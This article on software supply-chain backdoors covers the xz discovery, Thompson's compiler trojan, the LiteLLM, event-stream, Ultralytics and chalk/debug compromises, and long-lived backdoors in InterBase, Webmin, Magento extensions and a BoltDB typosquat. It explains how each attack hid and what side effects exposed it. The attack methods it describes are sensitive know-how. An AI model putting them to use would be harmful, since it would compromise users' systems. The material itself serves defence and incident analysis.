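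Richard Jones, the Red Hat employee whom Jia Tan had been pressing to adopt the new version, ran some of xz's own tests under Valgrind and found no errors. By the afternoon he had seen the error in another project. He then wrote a program that only loaded liblzma. Valgrind reported 112 errors in it, and its output included _get_cpuid, the function that Freund later noticed.

A bug in the backdoor caused the warning. The backdoor relied on a particular arrangement of data on the stack, the memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. Fedora had recently begun to compile its software with frame pointers, extra markers on the stack that help profiling tools, which changed this arrangement. Freund had seen the warning too because he compiled his PostgreSQL tests with frame pointers to make profiling easier.

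The errors seemed to involve ifuncs, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function at start-up. Jones therefore rebuilt xz without ifuncs, and the errors stopped. Jones (2024) told Fedora's developers that the fix was temporary, and that nobody was quite sure of the cause or had a complete trace yet. The workaround had in fact removed the backdoor, because the hidden script did nothing when ifuncs were off.

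There was also an innocent explanation. Gentoo users had been reporting crashes in version 5.6.0 since the day of its release, and according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* these probably came from a real bug in the ifunc code. Jia Tan committed two apparently genuine fixes for it on 5 March, so another ifunc problem a few days later would not have been surprising.

On 8 March Jia Tan committed a decoy change, presented as a fix for the Valgrind errors. The real fix came on 9 March, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files that contained the backdoor. Both changes went into version 5.6.1. Jones credited the decoy with the fix in the bug report that day, and Fedora closed the report about two hours later. After the disclosure another developer, Mark Wielaard, read the decoy and found it somewhat plausible, partly because Valgrind can mishandle ifuncs. He doubted that he would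 have recognised it as suspicious.

Fedora then undid the protection in its development branch, which was to become Fedora 41, by moving to 5.6.1 and switching ifuncs back on. Fedora 40 had entered its beta period, when few changes go in, and kept 5.6.0 with ifuncs off. Red Hat named both Fedora releases in its announcement on 29 March. Jones said the same day that Fedora 40 "got lucky" and that Fedora 41 was less lucky. He also thought that inspecting the tarball for days would probably not have revealed the malicious code, because it was so well disguised.

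On 4 March, the people handling the report might have done better to ask why a program that did nothing was running so much code in a compression library. But they had a failing test suite, an approaching release and an upstream maintainer who promptly answered with a fix, so they handled the report as competent packagers normally handle a bug.

### How much of the discovery was luck

Bruce Schneier wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) that the cybersecurity world "got really lucky". Freund wrote on Mastodon, as AndresFreundTec, that he had found the problem by accident and that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences.

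On the podcast, Freund listed several coincidences that helped him find the backdoor. Before other PostgreSQL releases, he had spent more of his time polishing his own work, so in another release cycle he might not have been benchmarking at all. His server had slow processor cores and was running without the temporary speed boost that most processors offer, so the delay was longer than on his laptop. He had turned off password logins. Otherwise he might have assumed that sshd was busy with the cryptography for checking passwords. He had also seen the Valgrind warning, and is not sure he would have found the cause without it. Debian did not adopt version 5.6.1, which removed the Valgrind errors and some revealing function names, until 27 March. If that version had arrived earlier, he might not have found the cause.

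The discovery was only partly luck. Performance engineers often turn off the processor's speed boost to get steadier results, and Freund had a good reason to use frame pointers. Distributions also publish unstable branches partly so that users find problems before a stable release. It was less predictable that one person would get both warnings, remember the first when he saw the second, and know enough about dynamic loading to investigate.

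The attacker's mistakes mattered at least as much. Freund suspects that skilled people developed the techniques and less experienced people overused them, looking up far more symbols than they needed. But some of the complexity was unavoidable because sshd's table of function addresses was read-only. This didn't block the attack, but it forced the attacker to use a less direct method with more chances for mistakes. Freund said the case raised his opinion of defenses that attackers can bypass only with extra effort, which someone might notice.

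Freund is unsure whether somebody else would have found the backdoor, but he doubts that it would have survived for years in its original form. Its symptoms appeared on every affected server, and many more people would have encountered them after a wider release. But many programs waste processor time without anyone investigating, and the one group that did investigate the Valgrind errors had accepted a false explanation. The attacker had already fixed one symptom and could have fixed the delay in the next version. Freund thinks that the most likely way to find the backdoor after that would have been to investigate an actual break-in.

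So someone would probably have found this clumsy version eventually, but the timing was lucky. Schneier estimated that the backdoor was weeks away from becoming part of both Debian and Red Hat Linux.

### The systemd change of 5 March

The attack might also have failed without anyone discovering it. On 5 March 2024 the systemd project merged a change that stopped libsystemd from loading liblzma automatically. After the change, libsystemd would load a compression library only when a program asked for a job that needed one, such as reading compressed log files. sshd never does this, so it would not have loaded the backdoored library, even on machines that had it installed.

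Systemd uses dlopen(), a function that loads a library on request, mainly to make small disk images easier to build, not for security. *Identifying dependencies used via dlopen()* (Alden, 2024) quotes Lennart Poettering, a leading systemd developer, on this main aim.

The systemd change was still unreleased when Freund went public. Distributions about to publish a new version would probably have shipped the older systemd, leaving servers that ran them exposed until the next upgrade. The change would have broken this particular attack in later releases.

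The change might not have stopped the attacker for good. In the LWN discussion *A backdoor in xz*, a reader called epa (2024) asked why sshd needed compression code just to report to systemd. Critics of the change said that it only hid the dependency, and that a malicious library could find other ways in. Its defenders replied that code that never loads can't do anything to sshd. Freund pointed out that even if sshd did load the library later, its table of function addresses would already be read-only, so the attack would be harder to carry out and easier to detect.

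There was a possible second route into sshd. In the mailing-list thread that began with Freund's announcement, a participant using the name Solar Designer quoted Poettering's warning that libselinux, part of a separate Linux security system, also loads liblzma and often ends up inside sshd. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found no such link. Liblzma might also have loaded too late on this route for the existing backdoor to work, although the attacker could have written a different one.

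In a reply to Freund's announcement, Solar Designer described patching one version of sshd half a year earlier so that a short-lived separate process reported to systemd, and the main login server never had to keep libsystemd and its dependencies in memory. The patch was for Red Hat's enterprise system, which the backdoor had not reached, but it would probably have blocked this attack.

Freund and Beaumont both suspect that the approaching systemd change made the attacker rush. If they are right, the change helped expose the backdoor, because a less hurried attacker might have noticed the half-second delay and removed it.

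In April 2024, OpenSSH's developers added their own code for notifying systemd, for version 9.8, so distributions no longer needed libsystemd for this purpose. The notification is a single line of text, and Poettering had long advised other projects to write their own code to send it. At Freund's suggestion, the developers also made sshd check whether it accepts a certificate's signature type before trying to verify the signature, which leaves less code for strangers to attack.

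### Cleaning up after the disclosure

Debian went back to the old version of xz on 28 March, the day of the private warning. Its package tools normally treat a lower version number as out of date, so Debian published the old code as "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". On the same day, Arch Linux stopped using the project's tarball and began building xz from the repository. GitHub then disabled the repository, which protected new users but hindered people studying the attack. The links in Freund's announcement stopped working, and others had to post copies from elsewhere.

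Distributions had to do more than remove the library, because they had also been using it on the machines that build their packages. On 30 March Debian stopped its builds and reinstalled those machines from its stable release, presumably in case the malicious code had spread beyond the isolated build environment. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, discarded every package built for its next release since the backdoored code appeared, rebuilt them all on fresh machines, and delayed the beta version by a week. Nobody had shown that any of those packages were harmful, but checking each one would have been harder than rebuilding it.

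Copies that people had already made were harder to recall. A container image packages a program with the parts of an operating system it needs, and developers often build new images on top of old ones. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported that at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a large public collection, still contained the backdoor. Some were Debian's own images from March 2024, which their maintainers had decided to keep as historical artefacts. To exploit such an image, an attacker would need Jia Tan's private key and a container running sshd that outsiders could connect to.

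## Other hidden code given away by its side effects, from 1975 to 2026

Side effects exposed hidden code long before xz. Around 1975 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made a compiler at Bell Labs that put a backdoor into another program. Thompson explained the method in the 1983 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which programmers still cite to show that reading source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. Fewer people know that some colleagues had copied the compiler and noticed that it kept growing.

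### How Thompson's compiler copied its own backdoor

A compiler is a program that must itself be compiled, usually with an older copy of the same compiler. Information can pass from one copy to the next without appearing in the source code. Thompson's example was the symbol \n, which programmers write for a new line. The compiler must turn it into the number 10, so the compiler's source has to contain that number the first time. Once a working copy exists, a programmer can rewrite the source to read, in effect, "\n means \n", and the old copy will supply the number. Every later copy then handles the symbol correctly, although the number 10 is nowhere in the source.

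Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that compared each line it read with a line from login, the program that checks passwords. When it found that line, it added instructions to accept the password "codenih" for any existing account.
2. Thompson added a second check, for lines from the compiler's own source. When the code found these, it inserted a complete copy of itself, including both checks. For this it carried its own text as a long list of numbers, which it wrote out twice, once as program code and once as the list.
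3. Thompson compiled the altered source once and installed the result.
4. Thompson put the clean source back.

The compiler on that machine then added a secret password to the login program and copied its own backdoor into new compilers, even though the source code for both was clean.

In March 2023 Thompson told an audience that nobody had ever asked him for the code for his compiler backdoor. Cox asked for it that September and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix, as described in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The backdoor was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and the files dated from June 1975. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt the compiler and login from clean source, and could still log in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

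The compiler had an option that printed the source text after the first stage of processing. This would have shown the lines the backdoor added, so Thompson made the backdoor do nothing when a programmer used that option.

### The stray byte

The people who copied the compiler belonged to the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which worked on its own version of Unix at Bell Labs. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalled on a Unix history mailing list that PWB recompiled the compiler twice and it grew by one byte each time. He added that "the extra byte was my bug".

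According to Cox, the backdoor added an extra zero to its stored text each time it copied itself. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, so nobody can check exactly how this happened.

A compiler that grows every time it is rebuilt from the same source is much harder to explain than a single change in size, because something that is not in the source must be passing from copy to copy. In Cox's experiment, the backdoored compiler was 12,918 bytes long and the clean one 10,724, but anyone who saw only the larger one could have attributed its size to new features. A compiler's first rebuild can also differ slightly from the original for harmless reasons. Cox's differed by six bytes because the compiled program contained the name of its source file, and the next rebuild was identical.

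Accounts differ on how much of this PWB understood. Douglas McIlroy, a colleague of Thompson's, was impressed that PWB had found the hidden code without looking for it. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, wrote that a vigilant person in the group had noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and "grabbed it". Thompson replied that PWB had played with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part, and might never have realised what was going on. In the 2023 talk, Thompson said more definitely that they had not found out.

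A third participant, Linderman (2021), recalled in *Thompson trojan put into practice* that Larry Wehr had listed the function names in the compiled program, possibly because of the extra byte, and found one that did not appear in the source. If that is right, PWB had good evidence of hidden code, even if nobody there worked out what it was for. Cox compared many tellings and concluded that PWB had discovered something was wrong and ended up with a clean compiler.

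Cox also pointed out that Unix at that time rounded the size of a compiled program up to an even number of bytes, so the compiler cannot have grown by one byte each time and would instead have grown by two bytes every second time. All these accounts are memories of events more than 45 years earlier, so small errors are likely.

They agree that the compiler never spread beyond PWB. Cox rejects a rumour that the altered login program had reached another company, partly because the rumour describes a secret user name, while the real backdoor used a secret password. Programmers can now test for such a backdoor by also building the compiler with an independent compiler.

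### The LiteLLM start-up file that kept starting itself

A fault in how the malicious code repeated itself also exposed the attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Users install it about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions.

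PyPI traces the theft to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats this as a working hypothesis, because every LiteLLM test run the company could inspect had installed a clean version of Trivy.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in one of the library's ordinary files and ran only if a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. In version 1.82.8, published at 10:52, the attackers added a file named litellm_init.pth. Python automatically processes .pth files whenever it starts, so installing the package was now enough to trigger the code, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

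The file launched a second Python process to carry out the theft. This new copy of Python also processed the file when it started, so it launched another, which did the same. Programmers call this runaway chain a fork bomb. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes it as a bug in the malware, which is surely right, since the attackers gained nothing by freezing the machines they were stealing from.

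One of those machines belonged to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM in its own product. At 10:58, six minutes after the release, the engineer's code editor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and an installation tool fetched the newest version. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer says the Mac, which had 48 gigabytes of memory, stuttered so badly that listing the running processes took tens of seconds. The processor was at 100%, and about 11,000 processes were running. The engineer photographed the screen and forced a restart at 11:09.

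Besides stealing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, the malware tried to install a permanent backdoor. It created the file for this at 11:07, but the restart stopped it before it had written anything to the file.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation, which the engineer carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. The photograph showed Python commands in an encoded form that both malware and programming tools often use, and Claude Code at first wrongly attributed them to one of its own sessions stuck in a loop. The engineer did not believe this and asked it to keep looking. At 11:40 a search of the installed packages found the malicious file. Claude Code then downloaded the package again inside an isolated container and found the same file there. The engineer e-mailed PyPI's security team at 11:58.

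Other people had noticed too. A user called isfinne had posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48. The attackers, who had taken over a maintainer's account, closed it at 12:49, and the discussion filled with hundreds of comments such as "Thanks, that helped!". *Malware Ran on My Mac Today*, by yhc509, describes over 1,000 Python processes and a computer that could not open a new command window.

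The published figures for how long the packages were available conflict. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written on behalf of LiteLLM, gave about 40 minutes. That cannot be right, because the FutureSearch engineer could still download version 1.82.8 at 11:58, more than an hour after its release. PyPI gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report, and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. Counting from 10:39 puts the first report at 11:58, the same time as the engineer's download. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the first report and in the hour after it.

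The bug that set off the fork bomb may have sped up the attack's discovery by hours or days, but probably not by months. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy commented that without the bug, the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer. But the attackers had boasted on Telegram that morning that a large supply chain attack was coming, and according to Boost Security, researchers were already trying to identify the target. The same wave of attacks also hit telnyx, another Python package, and PyPI automatically quarantined it after 3 hours 42 minutes, based on reports from sources it trusted.

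Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the company had accidentally published a master key in May and never revoked it. The attackers used the key to reach LiteLLM's GitHub accounts. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running more code remotely. The version appeared at 11:39 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

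### The event-stream deprecation warning

In 2018 a warning about an outdated function led to the discovery of malicious code in event-stream, a JavaScript package that 3,931 other packages depended on. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had not used it for years. Tarr wrote in a GitHub discussion (2018) that a stranger had e-mailed him offering to maintain it, so he had handed it over.

Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reconstructs how the new maintainer, right9ctrl, prepared the attack in stages. On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. Anyone who read the latest code would no longer have seen the dependency, but the many programs that still used version 3 continued to load it. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream came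 out with malicious code in the compressed file that programs load, but not in the readable version beside it.

The target was Copay, an app for storing bitcoin. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the payload was encrypted and disguised as test data, much as the xz backdoor was later. The decryption key was the description of the project loading the package. Only Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", decrypted the payload into working code, which stole the keys to accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash.

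But the code had to attempt the decryption everywhere it ran, because the only way to check the key was to try it. It used the function createDecipher, and version 11 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, printed a warning that this function was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. Jayden Seric saw the warning when starting nodemon, a tool for developers, and reported it on 29 October as an ordinary bug.

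The GitHub thread *Deprecation warning at start* shows how the fault turned into a security alert. Somebody posted a trace of the function calls that led to the warning, and it ended in flatmap-stream. On 20 November Ayrton Sparling followed the trace into the package and found what looked like a disguised payload. A later commenter pointed out that the attacker could have avoided the warning by adding two letters, because the recommended function, createDecipheriv, doesn't trigger it. Snyk also thinks the attack would have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning.

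The response was slow even then. According to Seric's account on GitHub (2018), Seric reported the attack to npm the day after Sparling discovered it, but the reporting form led to an error page. npm removed the packages on 26 November and wrote that it had learned of them that morning. Seric objected that npm had received the warning days earlier.

### The Ultralytics coin miner

On 4 December 2024 an attacker published a malicious version of the Python library from Ultralytics, whose YOLO models recognise objects in images. Schneier (2024), in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, put the library's total downloads at almost 60 million. According to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the added code was not in the public repository. When a user's program created a YOLO model, the code downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner.

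The miner in the Ultralytics package ran calculations continuously on victims' computers to earn money. CyberMaterial's *Ultralytics AI PyPI Library Compromised* reports that sudden jumps in processor use alarmed users. HiddenLayer's *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* dates the first reports to 5 December. The affected versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, were removed from PyPI the same day, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. An AI library is a fairly good place to hide a miner, since running a model can keep a processor busy anyway, but this miner evidently used too much processing power to go unnoticed.

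The attack continued after the miner was found. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker had first tampered with files that the project's automated build system kept for reuse. After the project had cleaned up, the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using an old access token that the project had not revoked. People had learned from the high processor use that the library was compromised, but not how the attacker had got in.

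### The chalk and debug build error

A failed build was one of the first public signs of an attack on chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages on 8 September 2025. The attacker used a fake e-mail about resetting two-factor authentication to get into the npm account of the packages' maintainer, Josh Junon. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attacker added malicious code to at least 18 packages. The code was meant for web browsers, where it redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker's addresses. According to Jscrambler's *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again*, it chose whichever address looked most like the correct one.

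But developers also use these packages on the machines that build and test their software. The malicious code called fetch, a function for requesting data over the internet. Every modern browser has fetch, but older versions of Node.js do not. Builds using those versions stopped with the error "fetch is not defined", which Jscrambler calls a lucky failure.

The Belgian security company Aikido also found the code, because it was scanning new package versions. The attack began at about 13:00 UTC, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025), and about an hour later someone warned Junon, who publicly confirmed the break-in. npm removed the malicious version of debug that day, according to the advisory in the US vulnerability database, NVD. Five days later Junon published new versions of the packages, partly to replace bad copies that companies might have stored in private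 registries.

### What leaked, and why

The table sorts these cases by the symptom people noticed and its cause. The last column gives the time from the first malicious release until someone recognised the code as malicious.

| Case | Symptom | Cause | Purpose | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler, about 1975 | Size: growth when recompiled | Extra state: a stray byte in the stored copy of its own text | Backdoor | Unknown |
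| event-stream, 2018 | Error message: a deprecation warning | Wrong assumption: that an outdated function would run silently | Theft of bitcoin keys from one app | 46 days |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Time: high processor use | Extra work: mining | Cryptocurrency mining | About a day |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Error message: a failed build | Wrong assumption: that fetch always exists | Diverting cryptocurrency payments | About an hour |
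| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Time: thousands of processes and a frozen machine | Wrong assumption: that the start-up file would not run again | Credential theft and an attempted backdoor | About an hour |

The xz backdoor caused memory errors, among other symptoms. LiteLLM's 11,000 processes must have used a lot of memory too, although the engineer mentioned only the overloaded processor.

Whether a more careful attacker could have avoided detection depends more on the cause of the symptom than on the symptom itself. A miner cannot avoid extra work because its calculations earn the money, so the attacker can only slow it down and earn less. The half-second delay in xz also came from extra work, but most of that work was avoidable.

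Extra state is easier to hide. Thompson's compiler had to carry a copy of its own text, which would have made it about 2,200 bytes too large even without the bug. But this one-time increase would have shown up only in a comparison with a clean copy. The stray byte from the bug, by contrast, was visible to anyone who compiled the same source twice and compared the sizes.

Most of the modern cases involved a wrong assumption about the host, the machine running the code. An attacker can test on a few machines, while a popular package soon runs on thousands of different ones. The event-stream code failed to account for newer versions of Node.js, and the chalk and debug code for older ones. Such mistakes are easy to fix once the attacker knows about them, but they can also stop an attack outright. jamie.build's *How to build an npm worm* describes a malicious version of eslint-scope, a package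 with 59 million downloads, that was meant to spread to other authors' packages. A bug in its script stopped it from spreading and led people to report it immediately.

These cases are well known partly because something visible went wrong. Hidden code without such a mistake is less likely to appear in a table like this, so the cases don't show that attackers usually give themselves away.

Side effects also have innocent causes far more often than malicious ones. In September 2026, between its two compromises of that year, LiteLLM released a version with an ordinary bug. Under certain conditions, a one-line change made a record of failed requests roughly double in size with every retry. One customer's process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the operating system kept shutting processes down because memory had run out. Judged by memory use alone, the bug was at least as alarming as anything the attackers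 had done.

The malicious cases usually stood out because of where the symptom came from. A tool for restarting programs has no obvious reason to decrypt anything, and a compiler should not contain a function that is missing from its source. The successful investigators traced the symptom to the code responsible and asked why it was there.

Only Thompson's code was a backdoor in the narrow sense of a secret way into a computer. The event-stream code fits the broader definition because it lay dormant until a particular app triggered it, but its purpose was theft. The March attack on LiteLLM was mainly credential theft. Its second stage was a backdoor, which failed on the FutureSearch engineer's machine. The Ultralytics miner and the code in chalk and debug were ordinary malware inside trusted packages.

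These purposes help explain why most of the discoveries took only hours or days. Code that mines coins or collects passwords from everyone who installs it runs immediately on many machines, and any mistake in it takes effect just as quickly and widely. The event-stream attacker targeted the users of a single app and tried harder to avoid notice. That attack lasted 46 days, compared with 34 for xz. For the last 22 of those 46 days, the warning that exposed it was already on GitHub, reported as a minor fault in nodemon.

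## Backdoors that lasted for months or years, and how they came to light

A backdoor that mostly waits for instructions uses very little processor time and may never cause a visible fault. Four such backdoors, in open-source programs or their add-ons, lasted between one and seven years. Nobody is known to have found any of them because a program ran slowly.

### The InterBase password

Borland, an American software company, sold the database program InterBase for years without publishing the program's source code. Motorola, Nokia, Boeing and the Boston Stock Exchange used InterBase, as Shankland reported in *Security hole found in Borland database* (2001).

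The earliest versions of InterBase had no access control. Borland added accounts and passwords in version 4.0, in 1994, and stored them in a special database inside InterBase. Schneier (2001) explained in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* that the program had to open this database to check a password, but could not open a database until it had checked a password. Borland's engineers solved this by writing a permanent account into the program, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct".

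Anyone who knew those two words could log in over the network and change every database on the server. An attacker could also plant programs in a database and, if InterBase was running with administrator rights, use them to take over the machine. Administrators could not delete the account or change its password with normal commands, according to CERT/CC's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001). (CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws.)

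CERT/CC attributed the account to Borland's maintainers and ruled out an intruder. Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase, said they had meant no harm. That is plausible, although Starkey had left in 1991, before they added the account. It was still a backdoor, because they built it deliberately and customers had not agreed to it.

Most accounts date the InterBase backdoor to 1994, but FreeBSD's *interbase contains remote backdoor* (2001) gives 1992. The first release with the backdoor was probably in 1994, since InterBase had no passwords to bypass before version 4.0. The backdoor would then have gone undetected for six to seven years.

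Borland released the source code in July 2000, and a group of programmers began their own version, called Firebird. On 18 December one of them, Frank Schlottman-Godde, found the account. The project stopped a planned release and fixed its copy. Borland received notice on 23 December, and CERT/CC published its warning on 10 January 2001. Within days, people were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers.

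CERT/CC (2001) had received no reports of anyone exploiting the account. This is weak evidence that nobody had exploited it, because an intruder who logs in with the right password looks much like any other user.

The account went unreported for more than six years while the code was closed, but for only five months once outsiders could read it, so the case is often used to promote open source. But the password was also in plain text in the compiled program, where a customer could have found it without the source. Schneier pointed out that the account might have remained unknown if this one programmer hadn't discovered it. A criminal could also have found it in the code during those five months and kept quiet.

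### The Webmin build server

Webmin is a tool for managing Unix servers from a web browser. Its backdoor was in the packages that users downloaded from the hosting site SourceForge, but never in the public GitHub repository.

In April 2018 an attacker broke into the server where the project built those packages. Joe Cooper, one of the developers, told The Register (2019) that he understood it to be an old machine in the home of Webmin's main author, Jamie Cameron. The attacker altered the script that lets users replace an expired password, adding Perl code that passed text to the operating system as a command. This let a stranger run commands with full administrator rights on a server running the altered script.

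The attacker then set the file's time stamp back. Git, which tracks changes to the source, normally rereads only files whose recorded details have changed. According to the project's statement, quoted in *Backdoors in Webmin* (Corbet, 2019), the altered script therefore did not show up when the developers compared their files with the repository.

Webmin 1.890 shipped with the backdoor. The clean script from GitHub then replaced the altered one, but in July 2018 the attacker altered the script again. This time the malicious code ran only if an administrator had set Webmin to ask users to replace expired passwords. This exposed fewer servers, but testing Webmin with its default settings would no longer have triggered the backdoor.

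The project replaced the build server on 10 September 2018, but the developers copied the build directory, including the altered script, from backups of the old machine. In Duo's *Backdoor Found in Webmin Utility*, Cameron says nobody can now determine how the attacker got in, because the old machine is out of service.

The backdoor became public when someone released a working exploit around the time of the hacker conference DEF CON. Rapid7's *Webmin password_change.cgi Backdoor* gives the disclosure date as 10 August 2019. The developers heard about it only a week later and released a clean version, 1.930, that day, so criminals had a week with a public exploit and no official fix. One developer wrote on the team's forum, Virtualmin, that he had set up alerts for news about Webmin but that the story had not reached the team until it grew bigger.

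Version 1.890 came out between April and July 2018, so the backdoor went undetected for 12 to 16 months. CNCF TAG Security's *Webmin backdoor* repeats the project's claim of more than a million installations and a count of over 215,000 Webmin servers visible on the internet. Both figures are upper limits on how many systems were exposed, since only version 1.890 was vulnerable with default settings and copies from GitHub were clean.

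Cameron eventually compared the exploited code with the repository. If the project had compared each release with a fresh copy of the source, it would probably have caught the change before any user installed it.

### The Magento extensions

Magento is an open-source platform for online shops. Outside companies supply extensions for it, such as pop-up windows and cookie notices. In *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025), the security company Sansec reported the same backdoor in 21 extensions, although its list names 22. They came from three suppliers, Tigren, Meetanshi and Magesolution. Attackers had broken into the suppliers' download servers and altered the packages there.

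The attackers disguised the backdoor as a licence check, which is common in commercial software. One function in the file accepted an upload that was supposedly a licence, and another ran the upload as code. In the packages from 2019, anyone who knew about these functions could use them. Later packages required a secret key, presumably to keep other criminals out.

Sansec found that attackers had been using the backdoor since at least 20 April 2025, and thought it strange that this had started only after six years. The Stack's *Dormant software backdoor wakes up puts hundreds of ecommerce stores at risk* quotes Andrew Henwood, who runs a security company. He thought it was either a very long-term plan or malware that somebody had forgotten and recently rediscovered. There may also have been earlier break-ins that nobody traced to the extensions, since few shops would have had reason to suspect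 a licence file.

The packages date from 2019 to 2022, so the backdoor could have been in place for at most six years. Meetanshi confirmed to The Stack that someone had hacked its server in 2019, and said it had released updated versions of the affected packages within 6 to 12 months. If so, some shops ran the backdoor for years after a clean version was available. Tigren at first denied a break-in, then, with Sansec's help, found the script in an old version of one extension. Magesolution did not respond to Sansec, and its backdoored packages were still on its website on 30 April 2025.

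Sansec estimated that 500 to 1,000 shops were running the backdoored software, including one owned by a $40 billion multinational. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of top ecommerce sites under attack following Magento supply chain flaw*, Sansec discovered the backdoor after attackers targeted one of its clients. Freund thought a repaired xz backdoor would most likely have been found the same way.

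### The BoltDB imitation

BoltDB is a Go database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. Its developers have archived the original repository, so programmers who want a maintained version look for other people's copies. An attacker took advantage of this by publishing a backdoored copy of boltdb/bolt under the name boltdb-go/bolt. Security researchers call a package with a deceptively similar name a typosquat.

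Go programmers normally download modules through a proxy, a server that stores each version the first time someone requests it and then serves that copy to everyone. This stops anyone from quietly changing a version that users already rely on. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how the attacker exploited this caching. The proxy stored the malicious version, 1.3.1, in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version's label on GitHub to point to clean code. After that, anyone reviewing the repository saw a harmless module, while Go's download command still fetched the malicious one.

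When a program opened its database, the backdoor connected to the attacker's server and ran any commands it received. The attacker had hidden the server's address in three large numbers with harmless-looking names such as "MaxMemSize". A short function recovered the address by joining the numbers, replacing every 5 with a dot and deleting every 6 and 7.

This backdoor continually tried to connect, retrying 30 seconds after each failure. An administrator who logged outgoing connections could have noticed, but there is no report that anyone did.

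The security company Socket, where Boychenko works, found the module with an automated scanner that uses AI to inspect packages as users would install them. Socket published the discovery on 4 February 2025, about 39 months after the proxy had stored the module. The proxy's copy had kept the malicious code available all that time, but also preserved the evidence. Google told TechRadar that the module was no longer on the proxy or GitHub (*A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*). The Go project listed the module in its vulnerability database as *GO-2025-3451* (2025).

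The number of people who installed the imitation is unknown. The 8,367 dependent packages used the real BoltDB, so they don't measure the harm.

| Case | Entry point | Hiding place | Dwell time | Reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterBase | Borland's own engineers | A fixed account in the program, whose source was closed until July 2000 | 6 to 7 years | All versions from 1994, with several large companies among the users | A Firebird programmer found it five months after the source opened |
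| Webmin | The project's build server | Packages on SourceForge, but not the repository | 12 to 16 months | At most about 215,000 servers visible on the internet, plus others on private networks | Someone published an exploit |
| Magento extensions | Three suppliers' download servers | A fake licence check | About 3 to 6 years | 500 to 1,000 shops | Attackers used it against a client of Sansec |
| BoltDB imitation | A misleading package name | The Go proxy's stored copy, with clean code on GitHub | About 39 months | Unknown | Socket's scanner flagged it |

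The backdoors in InterBase, Webmin, the BoltDB imitation and the Magento packages all lasted longer than the xz backdoor, which was public for 34 days, and none needed its technical sophistication. The InterBase account was defined by two words in a header file. Reading the public repository could have exposed only the InterBase backdoor, because the repositories for Webmin and the BoltDB imitation looked clean and the Magento attackers had altered finished packages.

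### How long malicious packages usually last

Individual cases don't show how long backdoors typically last. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry, between 2015 and 2019. On average, 209 days passed between a package's upload and the advisory that exposed it. The median was only 67 days, because a minority of very long-lived packages pulled the average up. The longest-lived was a version of rpc-websocket, which lasted 1,216 days after someone had taken over the abandoned package.

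The PyPI package jeilyfish, which stole login keys, was among the slower discoveries. It had been online for almost a year when another package appeared that did nothing malicious itself but loaded jeilyfish. Two weeks later somebody reported both, and PyPI deleted them. The first package might have stayed hidden for longer if the attacker hadn't published the second.

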